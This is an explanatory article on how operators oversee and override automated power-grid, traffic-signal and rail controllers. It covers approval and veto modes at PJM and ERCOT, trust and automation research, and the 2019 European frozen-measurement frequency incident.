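# Human override and trust in automated power grid and traffic signal control

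## The controllers, their operators and the ways to overrule them

For most of the day, software decides which power stations raise their output, how long a traffic light stays green and which of two late trains goes first, while people in control rooms watch and occasionally step in. A controller here is software that issues or proposes instructions to power plants, appliances, signals or trains. The operator is the person on shift who supervises it and may overrule it. An override is any human act that changes, blocks or replaces what the controller would have done.

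### Keeping a power grid in balance

The wires of an electricity network store almost no energy, so at every moment power stations have to produce what customers consume, plus losses. Any imbalance immediately changes the frequency, which is the number of cycles alternating current completes per second. North American grids run at 60 hertz and the British grid at 50. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from NERC, North America's grid reliability body, compares the system to a water utility in which pumps fill a tank and customers drain it. The water level represents frequency, and it falls if customers draw more than the pumps deliver.

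A power grid stores very little energy, mostly in the spinning mass of its generators. The generators all turn in step, and as soon as demand exceeds supply, they slow down and give up some of that energy. According to NESO's *What is frequency?*, the National Energy System Operator, which runs the British grid, must routinely keep frequency within 0.5 hertz of 50 and aims to keep it within 0.2. When a large generator fails, frequency can reach its lowest point in about ten seconds, which is faster than any control room reacts. The first response comes from governors, devices on each generator that sense the falling speed and feed in more power, much as cruise control does on a car. Governors stop the fall but do not bring frequency back to normal. Slower layers of control, run by software and supervised by people, do that.

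The fastest of these is load-frequency control, also known as automatic generation control. In North America the software recalculates at least every six seconds how far an area's production is from where it should be, and signals power plants to move the other way. NERC calls the quantity area control error. Without two small correction terms, the formula is:

Area control error = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

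The first bracket compares the power crossing the area's borders with what the area has agreed to sell or buy. The second part adds the area's duty to help hold frequency. B, a negative number in megawatts per tenth of a hertz, sets the size of that duty, and the 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz. Suppose an area with a B of −50 has agreed to import 300 megawatts but is importing 310, and frequency is slightly high at 60.01 hertz. The border term is −10 megawatts and the frequency term is +5, so the error is −5 and the area should generate 5 megawatts more. It should do so even though frequency is already high, because its share of the correction is to import 5 megawatts more than agreed, and it is importing 10 more. An operator could do this sum by hand but would struggle to repeat it every six seconds, all day.

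Every few minutes, automated dispatch software chooses which plants and batteries change output and by how much. California runs this calculation every five minutes, and so does Australia, as WattClarity's *About System Frequency* describes. The simplest version of the calculation finds the cheapest set of outputs that add up to forecast demand, with each plant inside its own minimum and maximum. Real dispatch software also has to respect the capacity of transmission lines and the speed at which plants can change output. Forecast accuracy matters a great deal because the software buys enough power to meet the forecast even when it is wrong. In Britain, a forecasting team prepares the forecast more than a day ahead and feeds it into the Electricity National Control Centre (ENCC), according to NESO's *What does a day in the ENCC look like?*

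In Britain, people make more of the decisions. Balancing engineers weigh the prices that plants and batteries offer for changing their output, then issue instructions through several tools. NESO introduced one of these, the Open Balancing Platform, in December 2023 for batteries and small units. It lets an engineer send hundreds of instructions with one command.

Demand response helps balance the grid by adjusting electricity use instead of supply, usually over hours. In a demand response event, a utility or its contractor reduces customers' electricity use for a limited period, often by changing thermostat settings. On a hot afternoon, it might raise the target temperature in several thousand homes by a couple of degrees so that air conditioners run less until the evening peak has passed. The people who feel the effect of the controller's instructions are residents at home rather than trained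 operators on duty.

### Timing signals and routing trains

A traffic signal has a simpler task, with three main settings: the cycle, the phase split and the offset. The cycle is the time the signal takes to serve every movement at the junction once. A phase is the part of the cycle when one group of compatible movements has right of way, and the phase split is how the signal divides the cycle among its phases. With a cycle of 90 seconds, a main road might get 55 and the side street 35, each including the amber and the short all-red pause. The offset is the delay between a fixed point in the cycle at one junction, usually the start of the main-road green, and the same point at the next. If two junctions lie 400 metres apart and traffic moves at 50 kilometres an hour, an offset of about 29 seconds lets a group of cars that leaves the first on green reach the second on green. This works only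 while the two cycles stay in step, so neighbouring signals generally share one cycle length.

Under fixed timing, engineers count traffic, work out a plan for each part of the day and let a clock switch between plans. The plans don't adjust as traffic changes. According to a National Academies survey of agencies that run adaptive systems, signals may need retiming every three to five years. The survey lists the cost of retiming among the reasons for buying an adaptive system, along with traffic that varies from day to day and within the day.

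Adaptive signal control continually changes the timings based on measured traffic. Detectors in or above the road register vehicles, and the software lengthens one phase, shortens another or shifts an offset, usually in small steps. Many ordinary signals also have detectors and can extend a green for an approaching car, but only within a plan that an engineer has fixed. With adaptive control, the engineer instead sets the bounds and priorities within which the software writes the plans. Adaptive control also depends on its detectors. Adaptive systems generally keep the older, simpler modes available, including plans that follow the time of day, as a fallback that takes over when the controller is off or has failed.

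On railways, automatic route setting uses the timetable to set the path for each train and decides which train goes first when some are late. The signaller watches the screens and can set a route before the software does, or disable the software for one section of track.

### Five ways to overrule a controller

Managers decide in advance whether a controller waits for a person's consent (approval mode) or acts unless a person stops it (veto mode). Operators override the controller during their shifts, and overrides differ in how much of its work they keep.

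The mildest kind of override changes the software's inputs. California ISO's *2025 Annual Report on Market Issues and Performance* (2026), from the market monitoring department of the organisation that runs most of California's grid, notes that all such organisations let operators adjust both the inputs and the outputs of their market software, because the models are complex and actual conditions differ from them. Operators usually adjust the demand forecast. If the forecast is 30,000 megawatts and the operator expects some generators to produce less than instructed, the operator can add 500, and the software then finds the cheapest way to supply 30,500. This is called a load adjustment, or conformance in California. It is quick and doesn't require the operator to judge any particular plant, but it is blunt, because the software treats the extra 500 megawatts as real demand and sets prices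 accordingly.

An operator can also block a single instruction. Under California ISO's *Real-Time Market Activities* (2024), a control-room procedure, the dispatcher reviews the results of the hour-ahead run, including planned exchanges with neighbouring grids, and may block any that would threaten reliability. A block doesn't specify a replacement, so if the blocked instruction was to supply 200 megawatts, that power has to come from somewhere else.

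An operator can replace the software's instruction with a manual one. In California, the operator does this by issuing an exceptional dispatch, which orders a particular plant to start or change output, when the software's solution may not address a reliability problem. For example, a plant may have to run to support voltage in its part of the network, a need that the day-ahead model does not directly represent. The operator is then responsible for the whole decision, including its cost.

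In Britain, a "skip" is easy to confuse with an override. NESO's *Skip rates* defines a skip as a case where the control room pays more for an action than it would have paid for an available alternative. The comparison is with price order, regardless of what any software recommended, so a skip can occur without anyone overruling a controller. It also need not be a mistake, because the cheaper unit may sit behind a congested line, or using it now may raise costs later in the day.

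Switching the controller off is the most drastic step open to an operator. Each step towards manual control gives the operator more work, usually when something else has already gone wrong. NERC's *Automatic Generation Control* (2005), a standard since replaced, required load-frequency control to run continuously unless that harmed the reliability of the wider grid, and required manual adjustment of generation if the control stopped working. The California procedure for dispatch also moves to manual control in steps. When the five-minute software cannot reach a solution, for instance because of bad data or a fault in the network model, the dispatcher runs a manual dispatch, and if that does not give the needed result, orders plants individually.

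The last kind of override is made by the customer, who can turn the thermostat back down during a demand response event without following a procedure or recording a reason. The householder doesn't know the state of the grid but may know that the baby's room is too hot, which is information the controller lacks. One override hardly matters to a utility, but several thousand on the same afternoon would eliminate the reduction in demand it was counting on.

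### Trust, over-reliance and disuse

An operator who can overrule a controller must still judge when to do so. Much of the vocabulary for errors in this judgment comes from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on it too much, from disuse, which is neglecting or underusing it. For the controllers described here, misuse means following a controller, or failing to check it, when it is wrong, and disuse means overriding it or switching it off when it is right.

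Parasuraman and Riley argued that false alarms are a common cause of disuse of automation, and that designers make them more likely by ignoring how rare the fault is. If a fault occurs in one of every thousand intervals, an alarm that catches every fault but also sounds in 1 per cent of healthy intervals will sound about ten times when there is no fault for each time it sounds for a real one. An operator who learns to dismiss the alarm will be right about ten times in eleven but will miss the real fault.

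Both labels depend on whether the controller was right, which is often hard to establish. Once an operator has added 500 megawatts to the forecast, nobody can observe what would have happened that evening without the addition. The record may be equally uneventful whether or not the adjustment was needed. A count of overrides is therefore little help in judging their quality unless someone works out what the controller would have done and what would have resulted.

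Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, and it does not always match trust. An operator may trust the software but leave it off because engaging it takes too long, or distrust it but use it because they have too many other tasks.

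Trust is calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Lee and See call too much trust overtrust, which leads to misuse, and too little distrust, which leads to disuse. They also describe trust by its resolution, meaning how finely it separates better from worse performance, and its specificity, meaning whether it attaches to particular functions and moments or to the system as a whole. In a control room, trust needs to fit how well the controller performs in the current situation. An operator who trusts dispatch software moderately at all hours may be right on average but wrong nearly all the time, if the software does very well on calm nights and badly when solar output collapses at sunset.

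Operators can base their trust in the controller on its record, on an understanding of how it works, or on knowing what its designers built it for. Lee and See call these performance, process and purpose, and suggest that trust based on only one of them is fragile. A good record is the easiest of the three to obtain, but it is a poor guide to conditions it does not cover.

### Bainbridge's argument

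Operators matter most in those unfamiliar conditions, but they may be badly placed to help. The best-known account of why is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. She observed that designers tend to see the operator as unreliable and try to remove the person from the system, but leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks form an arbitrary and difficult collection, and the operator must also watch the automation and take over when it fails.

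Taking over from an automated system requires skills that monitoring it does not exercise. Without practice, operators lose the fine timing of manual control. They also lose knowledge of how the process behaves, because people learn this by acting and seeing the results, and readily recall only what they use often. Operators in active control keep a picture of the current situation in mind. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter or half an hour before their shift to build this picture, whereas someone who must take over suddenly has to act without it. A take-over usually means that something is wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average and a lighter load at that moment, but automation tends to leave them with less skill and a heavier load.

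Monitoring is also difficult, because people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Alarms therefore have to detect problems, and someone has to notice when the alarms fail. Checking decisions is harder still. If a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the person cannot verify in real time that it is following its rules. They can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, yet the computer was usually installed because human judgement fell short. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She concluded that if people must follow the computer's decisions in detail, it has to use methods and a pace they can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

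Her remedies included a short spell of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, time on a simulator. She acknowledged that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. Where stopping the process is cheap and simple, it can shut down automatically, so the operator doesn't have to deal with the fault. This doesn't work for a power grid, because a shutdown is the disaster that operators are there to prevent. She also suspected that the first generation of automated plants relied on skills its operators had gained under manual control, which their successors would not have.

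The argument applies more strongly to some kinds of override than to others. A dispatcher who adjusts the demand forecast every evening gets plenty of practice at that task and keeps a fair sense of what the grid is doing. But this gives no practice in running the whole fleet of power stations by hand, and as the software improves, there are fewer real occasions to learn. Bainbridge therefore thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest spending on operator training.

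## Deciding what the controller may do without approval

Bainbridge's point that people cannot check a faster machine in real time matters more for some actions than for others. An operator with an hour to decide whether to start a power station can ring the plant, check the weather and ask a colleague, but nobody can review each control signal when one goes out every two seconds. Managers therefore decide for each kind of action how much the controller may do alone.

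Managers can give the controller one of four levels of authority. At the lowest, it can only advise. It has no connection to the equipment, and the operator decides whether to act on what the screen shows, such as a probable jump in demand at six o'clock. In approval mode, the controller waits for a person's consent before acting. In veto mode, it acts unless someone stops it, as automatic route setting does on a railway. At the highest level, it acts within hard limits. Nobody reviews individual instructions, but separate equipment or logic stops the controller at a fixed bound, such as the maximum output of a plant.

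Approval mode and veto mode can show the operator the same proposal and the same two buttons. If the operator is too busy to respond, the controller does nothing in approval mode but acts in veto mode. The choice between them depends on whether a missed action or an unchecked one would do more harm. On a power grid, doing nothing also carries risk, because demand keeps changing while the plants follow an increasingly outdated instruction.

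### How much checking one operator can do

An operator needs time to check each proposal before it has to take effect, and enough time overall to check all of them. If 12 proposals arrive each hour and each takes four minutes to check properly, checking takes 48 minutes of every hour, which leaves 12 for telephone calls, alarms and everything else.

A second controller with the same output would give the operator 96 minutes of checking to do each hour. The operator could check 15 of the 24 proposals and approve the other nine unchecked, or spend two and a half minutes on every proposal instead of four. Either way, the log would show 24 approvals, and a manager reading it could not tell that the operator had skipped or shortened checks.

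Even 48 minutes is manageable only when proposals come at regular intervals. If they arrive at random and each check takes the same time, queueing theory gives the average wait before the operator starts on a proposal:

Average wait = u × c ÷ (2 × (1 − u))

Here u is the share of the operator's time spent checking. When u is 0.8 and c is 4 minutes, the wait is eight minutes, twice as long as the check. An instruction intended for the next five minutes would have expired by then. At six proposals an hour, u falls to 0.4 and the wait to about 80 seconds. An operator who has to respond promptly therefore needs to be idle for much of the hour, which is hard to justify in a staffing budget.

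Whether a check is worth making at all depends on how often the controller is wrong and what its errors cost. For one proposal, the value of the check is roughly:

Net value = p × d × L − (1 − p) × f × M − D

The proposal is wrong with probability p. The operator catches a wrong proposal with probability d, which prevents a loss of L. The operator rejects a good proposal with probability f, and each such rejection causes a loss of M. D covers the operator's time and the harm done by the delay.

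Suppose an operator reviews each proposal the controller makes. If one proposal in 500 is wrong, a wrong one costs $100,000, and the operator catches half of them, review saves an average of $100 per proposal. If the operator also rejects one good proposal in 100, at $3,000 each, and time and delay cost $20 per review, those costs total about $50, leaving a net gain of $50. If the controller improves until only one proposal in 5,000 is wrong, the saving drops to $10 while the costs stay the same, so each review loses $40 even if the operator is as good as before. In practice the operator would probably be worse, since people are poor at watching for very rare events.

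By the same calculation, however, a check is worthwhile when the possible loss is very large. At one error in 5,000 and a loss of $10 million, the check saves $1,000 on average each time and easily pays for itself. Operators can therefore drop approval mode for a reliable controller's routine actions and keep it for a few dangerous ones.

Much of L depends on whether anyone can undo the action. An operator can stop a battery from discharging within seconds and lose only a little energy. Starting a large thermal plant commits the operator to burning fuel and running the plant for hours. A road agency can take down a diversion message at once, but drivers who have already left the freeway will still be on the side streets. Veto mode suits actions that can be undone quickly, such as discharging a battery, because a veto that comes a minute late still prevents most of the harm.

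### Approving power dispatch every five minutes

PJM, which runs the grid and the wholesale electricity market across a region from New Jersey to Illinois, uses approval mode for one of the fastest decisions that a person could plausibly approve. According to *EMS* (Shah, 2024), a training presentation by a PJM engineer, the dispatch software runs every five minutes, or whenever a dispatcher asks for it. It takes about a minute and a half to find a solution, which appears on the display 20 to 30 seconds later. The dispatcher reviews the result for 2 to 2.5 minutes and takes about three seconds to approve it, and the instructions go out to the plants about ten seconds later.

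These steps take four to five minutes, so they nearly fill the interval. Twelve reviews an hour take 24 to 30 minutes, about half of one dispatcher's time. A second stream of the same size would take the other half.

Dispatchers cannot verify a region-wide optimisation in two minutes, and PJM has not expected them to. Benner (2018), in *Markets Gateway to Case Approval Timing for ESR Dispatch*, described the task as a manual review "for reasonableness". Each run at that time produced three solutions, for low, middle and high demand, and the dispatcher picked the one that best matched how demand seemed likely to depart from the forecast. By August 2024 there were five, according to Shah (2024), in *Education*, another training presentation. The dispatcher therefore mostly judges demand. This is more realistic than the task Bainbridge called impossible, because a dispatcher may well know something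 about the next ten minutes that the forecast has missed.

The review is less likely to catch errors that leave the solution looking sensible. In an example Shah worked through, a solar farm's owner has declared that it can produce 100 megawatts, but it is producing 50. A transmission line is at its limit, and more output from the farm would relieve it. The software instructs the farm to produce 100 megawatts and, in its next run, treats the line as relieved. The extra 50 megawatts never arrive, so the line stays overloaded and the dispatcher has to manually order another plant to change its output. The proposed solution looks normal because the error is in the figure the owner supplied.

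Josyula (2019), in *Five Minute Dispatch and Pricing*, counted 242,076 solutions from PJM's dispatch software between January and May 2019 for Monitoring Analytics, the company that independently monitors PJM's market. Dispatchers approved about 62,000 of them, or 26 per cent. At the time, the software ran every three minutes and produced three versions each time, so a dispatcher who approved one version from every run would still have approved only 33 per cent. If dispatchers never approved two versions from the same run, they approved one in about 77 per cent of runs. On average they approved a solution every three and a half minutes, or about 400 a day.

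Benner reported that in the year to August 2018, 4.8 per cent of approvals took more than ten minutes and 0.2 per cent took more than twenty. Benner attributed the long delays to system upgrades and switches between main and backup market systems, so they are weak evidence of how long dispatchers spent thinking. Fast approvals were most frequent in the morning and evening, when demand changes quickly and an instruction soon goes out of date. Dispatchers therefore have to decide fastest when a poor choice of demand version probably matters most.

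Benner called the delay "a human performance variable" and described it as a risk that PJM accepted rather than approve an unreliable dispatch. Approval mode works at PJM partly because a faster controller, automatic generation control, runs every two seconds without anyone's approval, and the plants that respond to it make up the difference in the meantime. This controller also compares each plant's dispatch instruction with the limits that the plant has declared. The check takes none of the dispatcher's time but, as the solar farm shows, is no better than the declared figures.

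### What dispatchers pass over

In 2,341 of the solutions Josyula counted, the software could not find enough reserves, the spare capacity that a grid keeps ready in case a plant fails. Dispatchers approved 28 of these, or 1.2 per cent, compared with 26 per cent of solutions overall. Their decisions affect prices, because PJM calculates prices from approved solutions and a shortage can raise them steeply.

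Dispatchers may have been right to pass over most of these solutions. A version that assumes high demand can show a shortage when the others do not, and the dispatcher may have good reason to expect lower demand. Figures for 2025 partly fit this explanation. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) counted 5,496 five-minute intervals, 5.2 per cent of the year, in which at least one solution showed a shortage. In two-thirds of them, only one did. More than one solution showed a shortage in the other 1,824 intervals, but PJM applied shortage prices in only 147 intervals all year. These counts cannot establish whether reserves were actually short when PJM did not apply shortage prices.

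Without written criteria, neither a dispatcher nor a monitor can show whether such a choice was correct. On 10 July 2018, PJM's area control error fell too low. PJM's *Five Minute Pricing Problem Statement* (2019) records that the event prompted a review of the manual, which raised basic questions, including who approves the solutions and by what criteria. Monitoring Analytics has asked for clear criteria since 2018 and gives the request high priority. It considers that PJM has only partly met the request, because the rules now cover approval when reserves are short but not which version a dispatcher should choose or how far to adjust the demand forecast.

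PJM has also considered removing the dispatcher from this step. According to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2020), PJM told the federal regulator in 2020 that it planned to approve solutions automatically as a long-term reform, but wanted more analysis of the benefits and the effect on reliability. The case concerned a mismatch between the instructions plants received and the prices they earned for following them. The market monitor replied that fixing the mismatch did not require automatic approval, and that the important change was to plan for plants to reach their new output in five minutes instead of ten.

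PJM moved to five-minute dispatch in November 2021, and Shah's presentations show dispatchers still reviewing and approving solutions in 2024, though under tighter rules. In a marked-up tariff, PJM (2022) committed to approving a solution for each five-minute target unless operational or technical problems prevent it. Under that wording, dispatchers can choose among versions of a solution but can't withhold them all simply because none looks right. This gives them less power than the word "approval" suggests, which is sensible for a grid because sending no new instruction is also a decision.

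Approval covers only the software's outputs, and operators have at least as much influence over its inputs. One input is the limit on how much power each transmission line may carry. PJM often enters a figure below the line's real limit, which leaves a margin for error. When the software cannot keep the flow under the entered limit, it adds a penalty to the price. Monitoring Analytics found that in 2025 PJM had reduced the limit in 83 per cent of the cases where a line exceeded its limit in the software, by an average of 5.1 per cent. Such penalties accounted for $4.58 billion of the $41.1 billion total cost of customers' real-time electricity.

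The monitor calculated that with the full limits, and everything else unchanged, the penalties would have added 3 cents per megawatt-hour to the price instead of $5.65. Other things would probably have changed too, and the calculation does not account for the overloads that a margin may prevent. But the sums are large enough to show that a rule about who approves the solution still leaves operators much of their discretion.

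The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90 per cent of the state's electric load, also runs its dispatch software every five minutes. In its June 2026 operating procedure, ERCOT (2026) instructs operators to verify that the software starts automatically on schedule and whenever frequency drops below 59.91 hertz or rises above 60.09. They watch its logs for warnings and errors. If an error appears, they call the service desk, tell the rest of the control room and try to resolve it.

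A solution normally takes no more than 20 seconds, and ERCOT considers it highly desirable to have at least three runs in any 15 minutes. In these steps the operator checks for signs that the software has failed, which takes far less time than comparing five versions of its answer. But an error log that records crashes may miss a run that finishes normally with bad data, like the solar farm's 100 megawatts.

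### Traffic plans that people approve in advance

For freeway crashes, proposals are rare, perhaps a few a day, so the operator has time to review each one, but several organisations have to agree. One agency runs the freeway, cities run the signals on the roads beside it, and a transit agency runs the trains that could take some of the drivers. If five agencies each needed five minutes to consider a plan, one after another, 25 minutes would pass before anything changed on the road.

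Integrated corridor management is the American name for running a freeway, its neighbouring streets and its transit lines together. Dallas and San Diego were the first to use decision-support software for this. Dallas started using it on the US-75 freeway in April 2013, and San Diego began full operation on I-15 in February 2014. Both relied on plans the agencies had agreed beforehand.

The Federal Highway Administration's *Elements of Business Rules and Decision Support Systems within Integrated Corridor Management* describes the rules Dallas used. The software checks how many lanes a crash affects, the speed and length of the queue, and conditions on the alternative routes. Suppose a crash affects two lanes, freeway traffic has slowed below 30 miles an hour and the queue is a mile and a half long. If the frontage road beside the freeway is still moving at more than 20 miles an hour, the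 rules point to a long diversion onto it. If the frontage road is slower than that but Greenville Avenue is not, the diversion uses both. If the queue reaches four miles and both roads are slow, the plan adds transit. The rules return the corridor to normal once no lane is affected, speed is above 30 and the queue is under half a mile.

The software then sends a candidate plan to a coordinator from the transit agency, who decides whether to use it. If the coordinator accepts, the separate agencies receive the plan and carry it out. By the time of FHWA's account, the Dallas agencies had developed and approved more than 400 plans and were revising them based on experience.

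Approving plans in advance means most of the checking happens before an emergency. Engineers can spend weeks studying how a diversion would affect a particular street, and the coordinator then only has to judge whether the plan fits the day's crash. This makes c small but keeps the check meaningful. Speed matters because Dallas also aimed to use models that predict traffic 30 minutes ahead, and taking 25 minutes to approve a plan would leave only five minutes of that warning.

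The drawback is that the software can offer only plans that someone has already thought of. Four hundred plans may cover the usual crashes at the usual places, but a chemical spill during a football match may fit none of them, or may fit one that sends drivers towards the stadium. The coordinator's approval and local knowledge that the rules lack are most valuable in such cases.

In San Diego, too, the software recommended, in near-real time, traffic strategies that the agencies had approved beforehand, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Demonstrating Integrated Corridor Management in San Diego*. The designers broke each response plan into action plans, and each action plan into commands for one system in one jurisdiction, so a city could see which of its signals or signs a regional plan would affect. They also wanted the software to keep monitoring the corridor after its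 first recommendation and to issue new ones as traffic changed. These updates make the plans fit better but give operators more decisions to make for each crash, and an operator who has just set up one diversion may be reluctant to replace it ten minutes later.

FHWA predicts that this arrangement could lead to disuse, because the coordinator will rely less on software that keeps proposing plans the agencies' agreements rule out. The prediction isn't based on observations from Dallas, but it matches Parasuraman and Riley's account of false alarms. To prevent this, the agencies have to tell the software's designers what their agreements will and won't permit. San Diego's team said its greatest challenge was getting this kind of engineering and operational knowledge from its partners into the software's design.

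The Dallas programme began in October 2006 and needed six and a half years of preparation before it reached operation. When FHWA awarded grants for 13 more corridors in 2015, including a 22-mile stretch of I-210 between Pasadena and La Verne in California, it restricted the money to preparatory work such as concepts of operations. Agencies that cannot wait that long can start with a simpler first phase, which FHWA says is increasingly popular. The corridor's own operators write the plans from experience, and each agency remains free to use a plan or ignore it. The partners can automate more of the process later, as they collect data on what works. Because they begin with advice and move towards approval mode, they have some record on which to base their trust before the software gains any authority.

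### Machine learning in grid control rooms

Machine learning, in which software derives its rules from data instead of having engineers write them, entered dispatch some time ago through the demand forecast. Shah explained that PJM's dispatch software uses a neural network to predict demand for the next six hours, updating the prediction every five minutes. Nobody approves each forecast separately, but the dispatcher sees its effect in the proposed solutions and can adjust the forecast up or down. A tool that only predicts may therefore still have considerable influence over what the plants do, so its formal status as a forecast is a poor guide to its authority.

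ERCOT uses machine learning mainly to inform its staff. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two forecasting tools, one for the charge remaining in batteries and one for large customers that can vary their consumption. Both forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. Each tool averages the forecasts of several models, with a further model for some kinds of extreme weather. Staff read the results on an internal website alongside other trends, so a bad forecast can mislead an operator but cannot change a power station's output by itself.

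ERCOT was also developing a tool to detect abnormal market prices, most of which it had traced to faulty data entering the dispatch software. The existing method relies on fixed rules and could miss some faults for more than six months. Early results suggested that the new tool would find and diagnose them faster. This is a good place to start, because a false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time but doesn't affect the grid. The tool would also address the weakness shown in PJM's solar example, since a dispatcher who has two minutes to judge a solution can hardly check the data behind it.

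In the same paper, ERCOT listed real-time advice from large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as a possible future use. Such a model would gather measurements from across the grid, identify problems and suggest adjustments. In an emergency, it might recommend load shedding, or deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. By the tests above, this is a strong case for approval mode because the proposals would be rare, a wrong one would do serious harm, and the outage could not be undone afterward. However, the operator may have only minutes to check the proposal.

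An explanation could make those minutes more productive. According to ERCOT, machine learning has been adopted slowly partly because it is hard to see how the models reach their answers, which makes experienced engineers reluctant to trust them. ERCOT describes several techniques that might help. One shows how much each input contributed to the result. Another, called a counterfactual explanation, shows what change in the inputs would have changed the result.

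The second kind seems better suited to a control room. An operator who learns that wind contributed 40 per cent to a recommendation has little to act on. An operator who learns that 300 megawatts more wind would have made the load shedding unnecessary can check the wind farms' actual output and see how near the margin is. Neither technique guarantees a sounder decision, though. An operator may accept a wrong answer faster if the explanation is fluent, and although ERCOT expects explanations to build trust, that trust may not be deserved.

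ERCOT considered the language models of August 2025 too unreliable for critical uses, citing their limited training on power systems, weak grasp of physical principles and lack of safeguards. Language models have improved greatly since then, and some of that assessment may be out of date. ERCOT also listed obstacles that do not depend on the quality of the model. Its data was scattered across departments and often incomplete and inconsistent, and few of its staff had training in machine learning.

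NERC's critical infrastructure protection standards are a further constraint, because they set security rules for the computers a control room depends on. ERCOT believes that NERC may have to revise some definitions before grid operators can use cloud computing for control room work. Many of the strongest models run only in their developers' data centres, so the standards may for now determine which AI tools a control room can use. They do not cover how well an operator can check a tool's proposals.

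A working group of CIGRE, an international association of power system engineers, surveyed 109 participants in 26 countries, 58 of them system operators, in late 2022 and early 2023. *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence* draws on that survey and examines five applications in detail: forecasting renewable output, testing whether the grid would stay stable after a fault, managing alarms, inspecting equipment from images, and relieving congested lines. The first four mainly give people information. Only congestion relief leads directly to an instruction that changes flows on the grid, so it makes the choice between requiring an operator's approval and letting the controller act unless an operator vetoes it more pressing.

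CIGRE warns that people who oversee fewer decisions may come to understand less about the effects of AI's actions. It takes the concern about over-reliance from the World Economic Forum's work on financial markets, where AI spread earlier, and not from incidents in control rooms. Bainbridge's account of how operators lose their mental picture of the process still gives the warning some support.

If the warning is right, approval mode does more than catch errors. A PJM dispatcher who compares several versions of the next ten minutes, twelve times an hour, has up-to-date knowledge of demand, reserves and overloaded lines when something breaks. The formula for the value of a check omits this benefit. A manager who removes approval because it almost never changes the outcome would have to find, and pay for, another way to keep the dispatcher informed.

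## Checking that the controller sees the real system

A dispatcher who reviews every solution is well informed only if the figures on the screen are accurate, and those figures seldom come from a source separate from the controller's. A substation meter measures the power on a line, a telecommunications link carries the reading to the control centre, and a data system passes it to both the controller and the operator's display. If the meter sticks or the link fails, the controller acts on a false reading, and the operator checking its work may see the same reading. The controller's instructions then look right to the operator, because they would be right if the reading were accurate.

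PJM's solar farm, which had declared 100 megawatts but was producing 50, was a small example of this. Detailed records of two larger ones, in Europe in January 2019 and in Ohio in August 2003, show what operators looked at, whom they called and why they took so long to find the fault.

### A frozen measurement in Continental Europe

The grid of Continental Europe runs at a single frequency from Portugal to Turkey, and each country or group of countries has a load-frequency controller that keeps its area in balance. At 13:25 on 9 January 2019, a telecommunications line failed between substations at St. Peter in Austria and Simbach in Germany. According to *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations*, the official account by ENTSO-E, Europe's association of grid operators, the failure cut off the readings from four lines that carry power across the border. The equipment sent a new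 value only when a reading changed, so a failed link looked the same as a steady flow. The controller at TenneT, which runs part of the German grid, kept using the last values it had received, a total export of 723 megawatts.

The figure was correct at that moment. German wind farms were producing 34 gigawatts, and some of that power was flowing south. By the next day, wind output had fallen as low as 4 gigawatts. Exports shrank and then reversed, until TenneT was importing as much as 330 megawatts over the same four lines. The controller still used the figure of 723 megawatts of exports, so at worst the error was more than 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

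European operators calculate the control error as:

Control error = (actual net export − scheduled net export) + K × (frequency − 50 Hz)

This is NERC's formula with K, in megawatts per hertz, in place of −10B. A positive error means the area is producing too much, so the controller lowers the output of the area's plants.

Suppose an area with a K of 5,000 plans to export 2,000 megawatts and does so, with 700 of them crossing lines whose readings then freeze. By the next evening the wind has dropped and the schedule is down to 1,300 megawatts. The true export is also 1,300, none of it over those lines, so the true error is zero and the controller should do nothing. But the frozen readings still add 700 megawatts, so the controller calculates an export of 2,000 and an error of +700, and orders plants to produce less.

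This creates a real shortage, and frequency falls across the whole continent. The combined K of all the areas was about 27,000 megawatts per hertz, so 700 megawatts lowers frequency by 700 ÷ 27,000, or 0.026 hertz (26 millihertz). The frequency term in the area's own formula then becomes −130 megawatts, which offsets a little of the mistake. The controller stops cutting when the true export has fallen to 730:

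(730 + 700 − 1,300) + 5,000 × (−0.026) = 130 − 130 = 0

The area is now 570 megawatts short of its schedule, but its display shows perfect balance. The displays in the other countries also show balance, because their governors have raised output in response to the low frequency and their combined exports are now 570 megawatts above plan, which exactly matches their own frequency terms. The shortage can therefore last indefinitely without any controller trying to correct it, and it uses up reserves that the grid keeps for emergencies.

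With the real error of about 1,000 megawatts, the same calculation gives 37 millihertz. ENTSO-E reports that frequency was low by 30 millihertz on average and by 60 at most. A persistent shortfall in Serbia, Macedonia and Montenegro, averaging 83 megawatts, adds only about 3 millihertz. K also varies with grid conditions, which may account for some of the remaining difference.

A deviation of this size is harmless by itself, but a second one that occurs every day made it dangerous. Traders sell power in blocks of time, and plants change output abruptly between blocks, whereas demand changes smoothly. Late in the evening, when demand is falling, many plants cut their output at the turn of the hour and leave the grid short for several minutes. At 21:02 on 10 January, a large dip of this kind coincided with the standing deviation of about 60 millihertz, and frequency fell to 49.808 hertz, the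 grid's largest deviation from 50 hertz since 2006.

The French grid operator, RTE, can automatically disconnect some industrial customers in such cases. Its equipment cut their demand by 1,250 megawatts within five seconds and by 1,700 within thirty. Frequency recovered quickly, but nearly all of the continent's 3,000 megawatts of automatic reserve was briefly in use. The sudden loss of a large power station during that time could have led to further disconnections.

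### Why the fault took 44 hours to find

Amprion, the German operator that monitors frequency for the northern half of the continent, noticed the deviation at about 10:00 on 10 January, more than 20 hours after it began. The main alarm procedure applied only when frequency was off by more than 50 millihertz for 15 minutes. Operators also tracked a clock that counts the grid's cycles and loses about two seconds an hour when frequency is 30 millihertz low. A lag of 20 seconds led only to a routine correction. Further measures began only at a lag of 60 seconds, which takes more than a day to build up at that rate.

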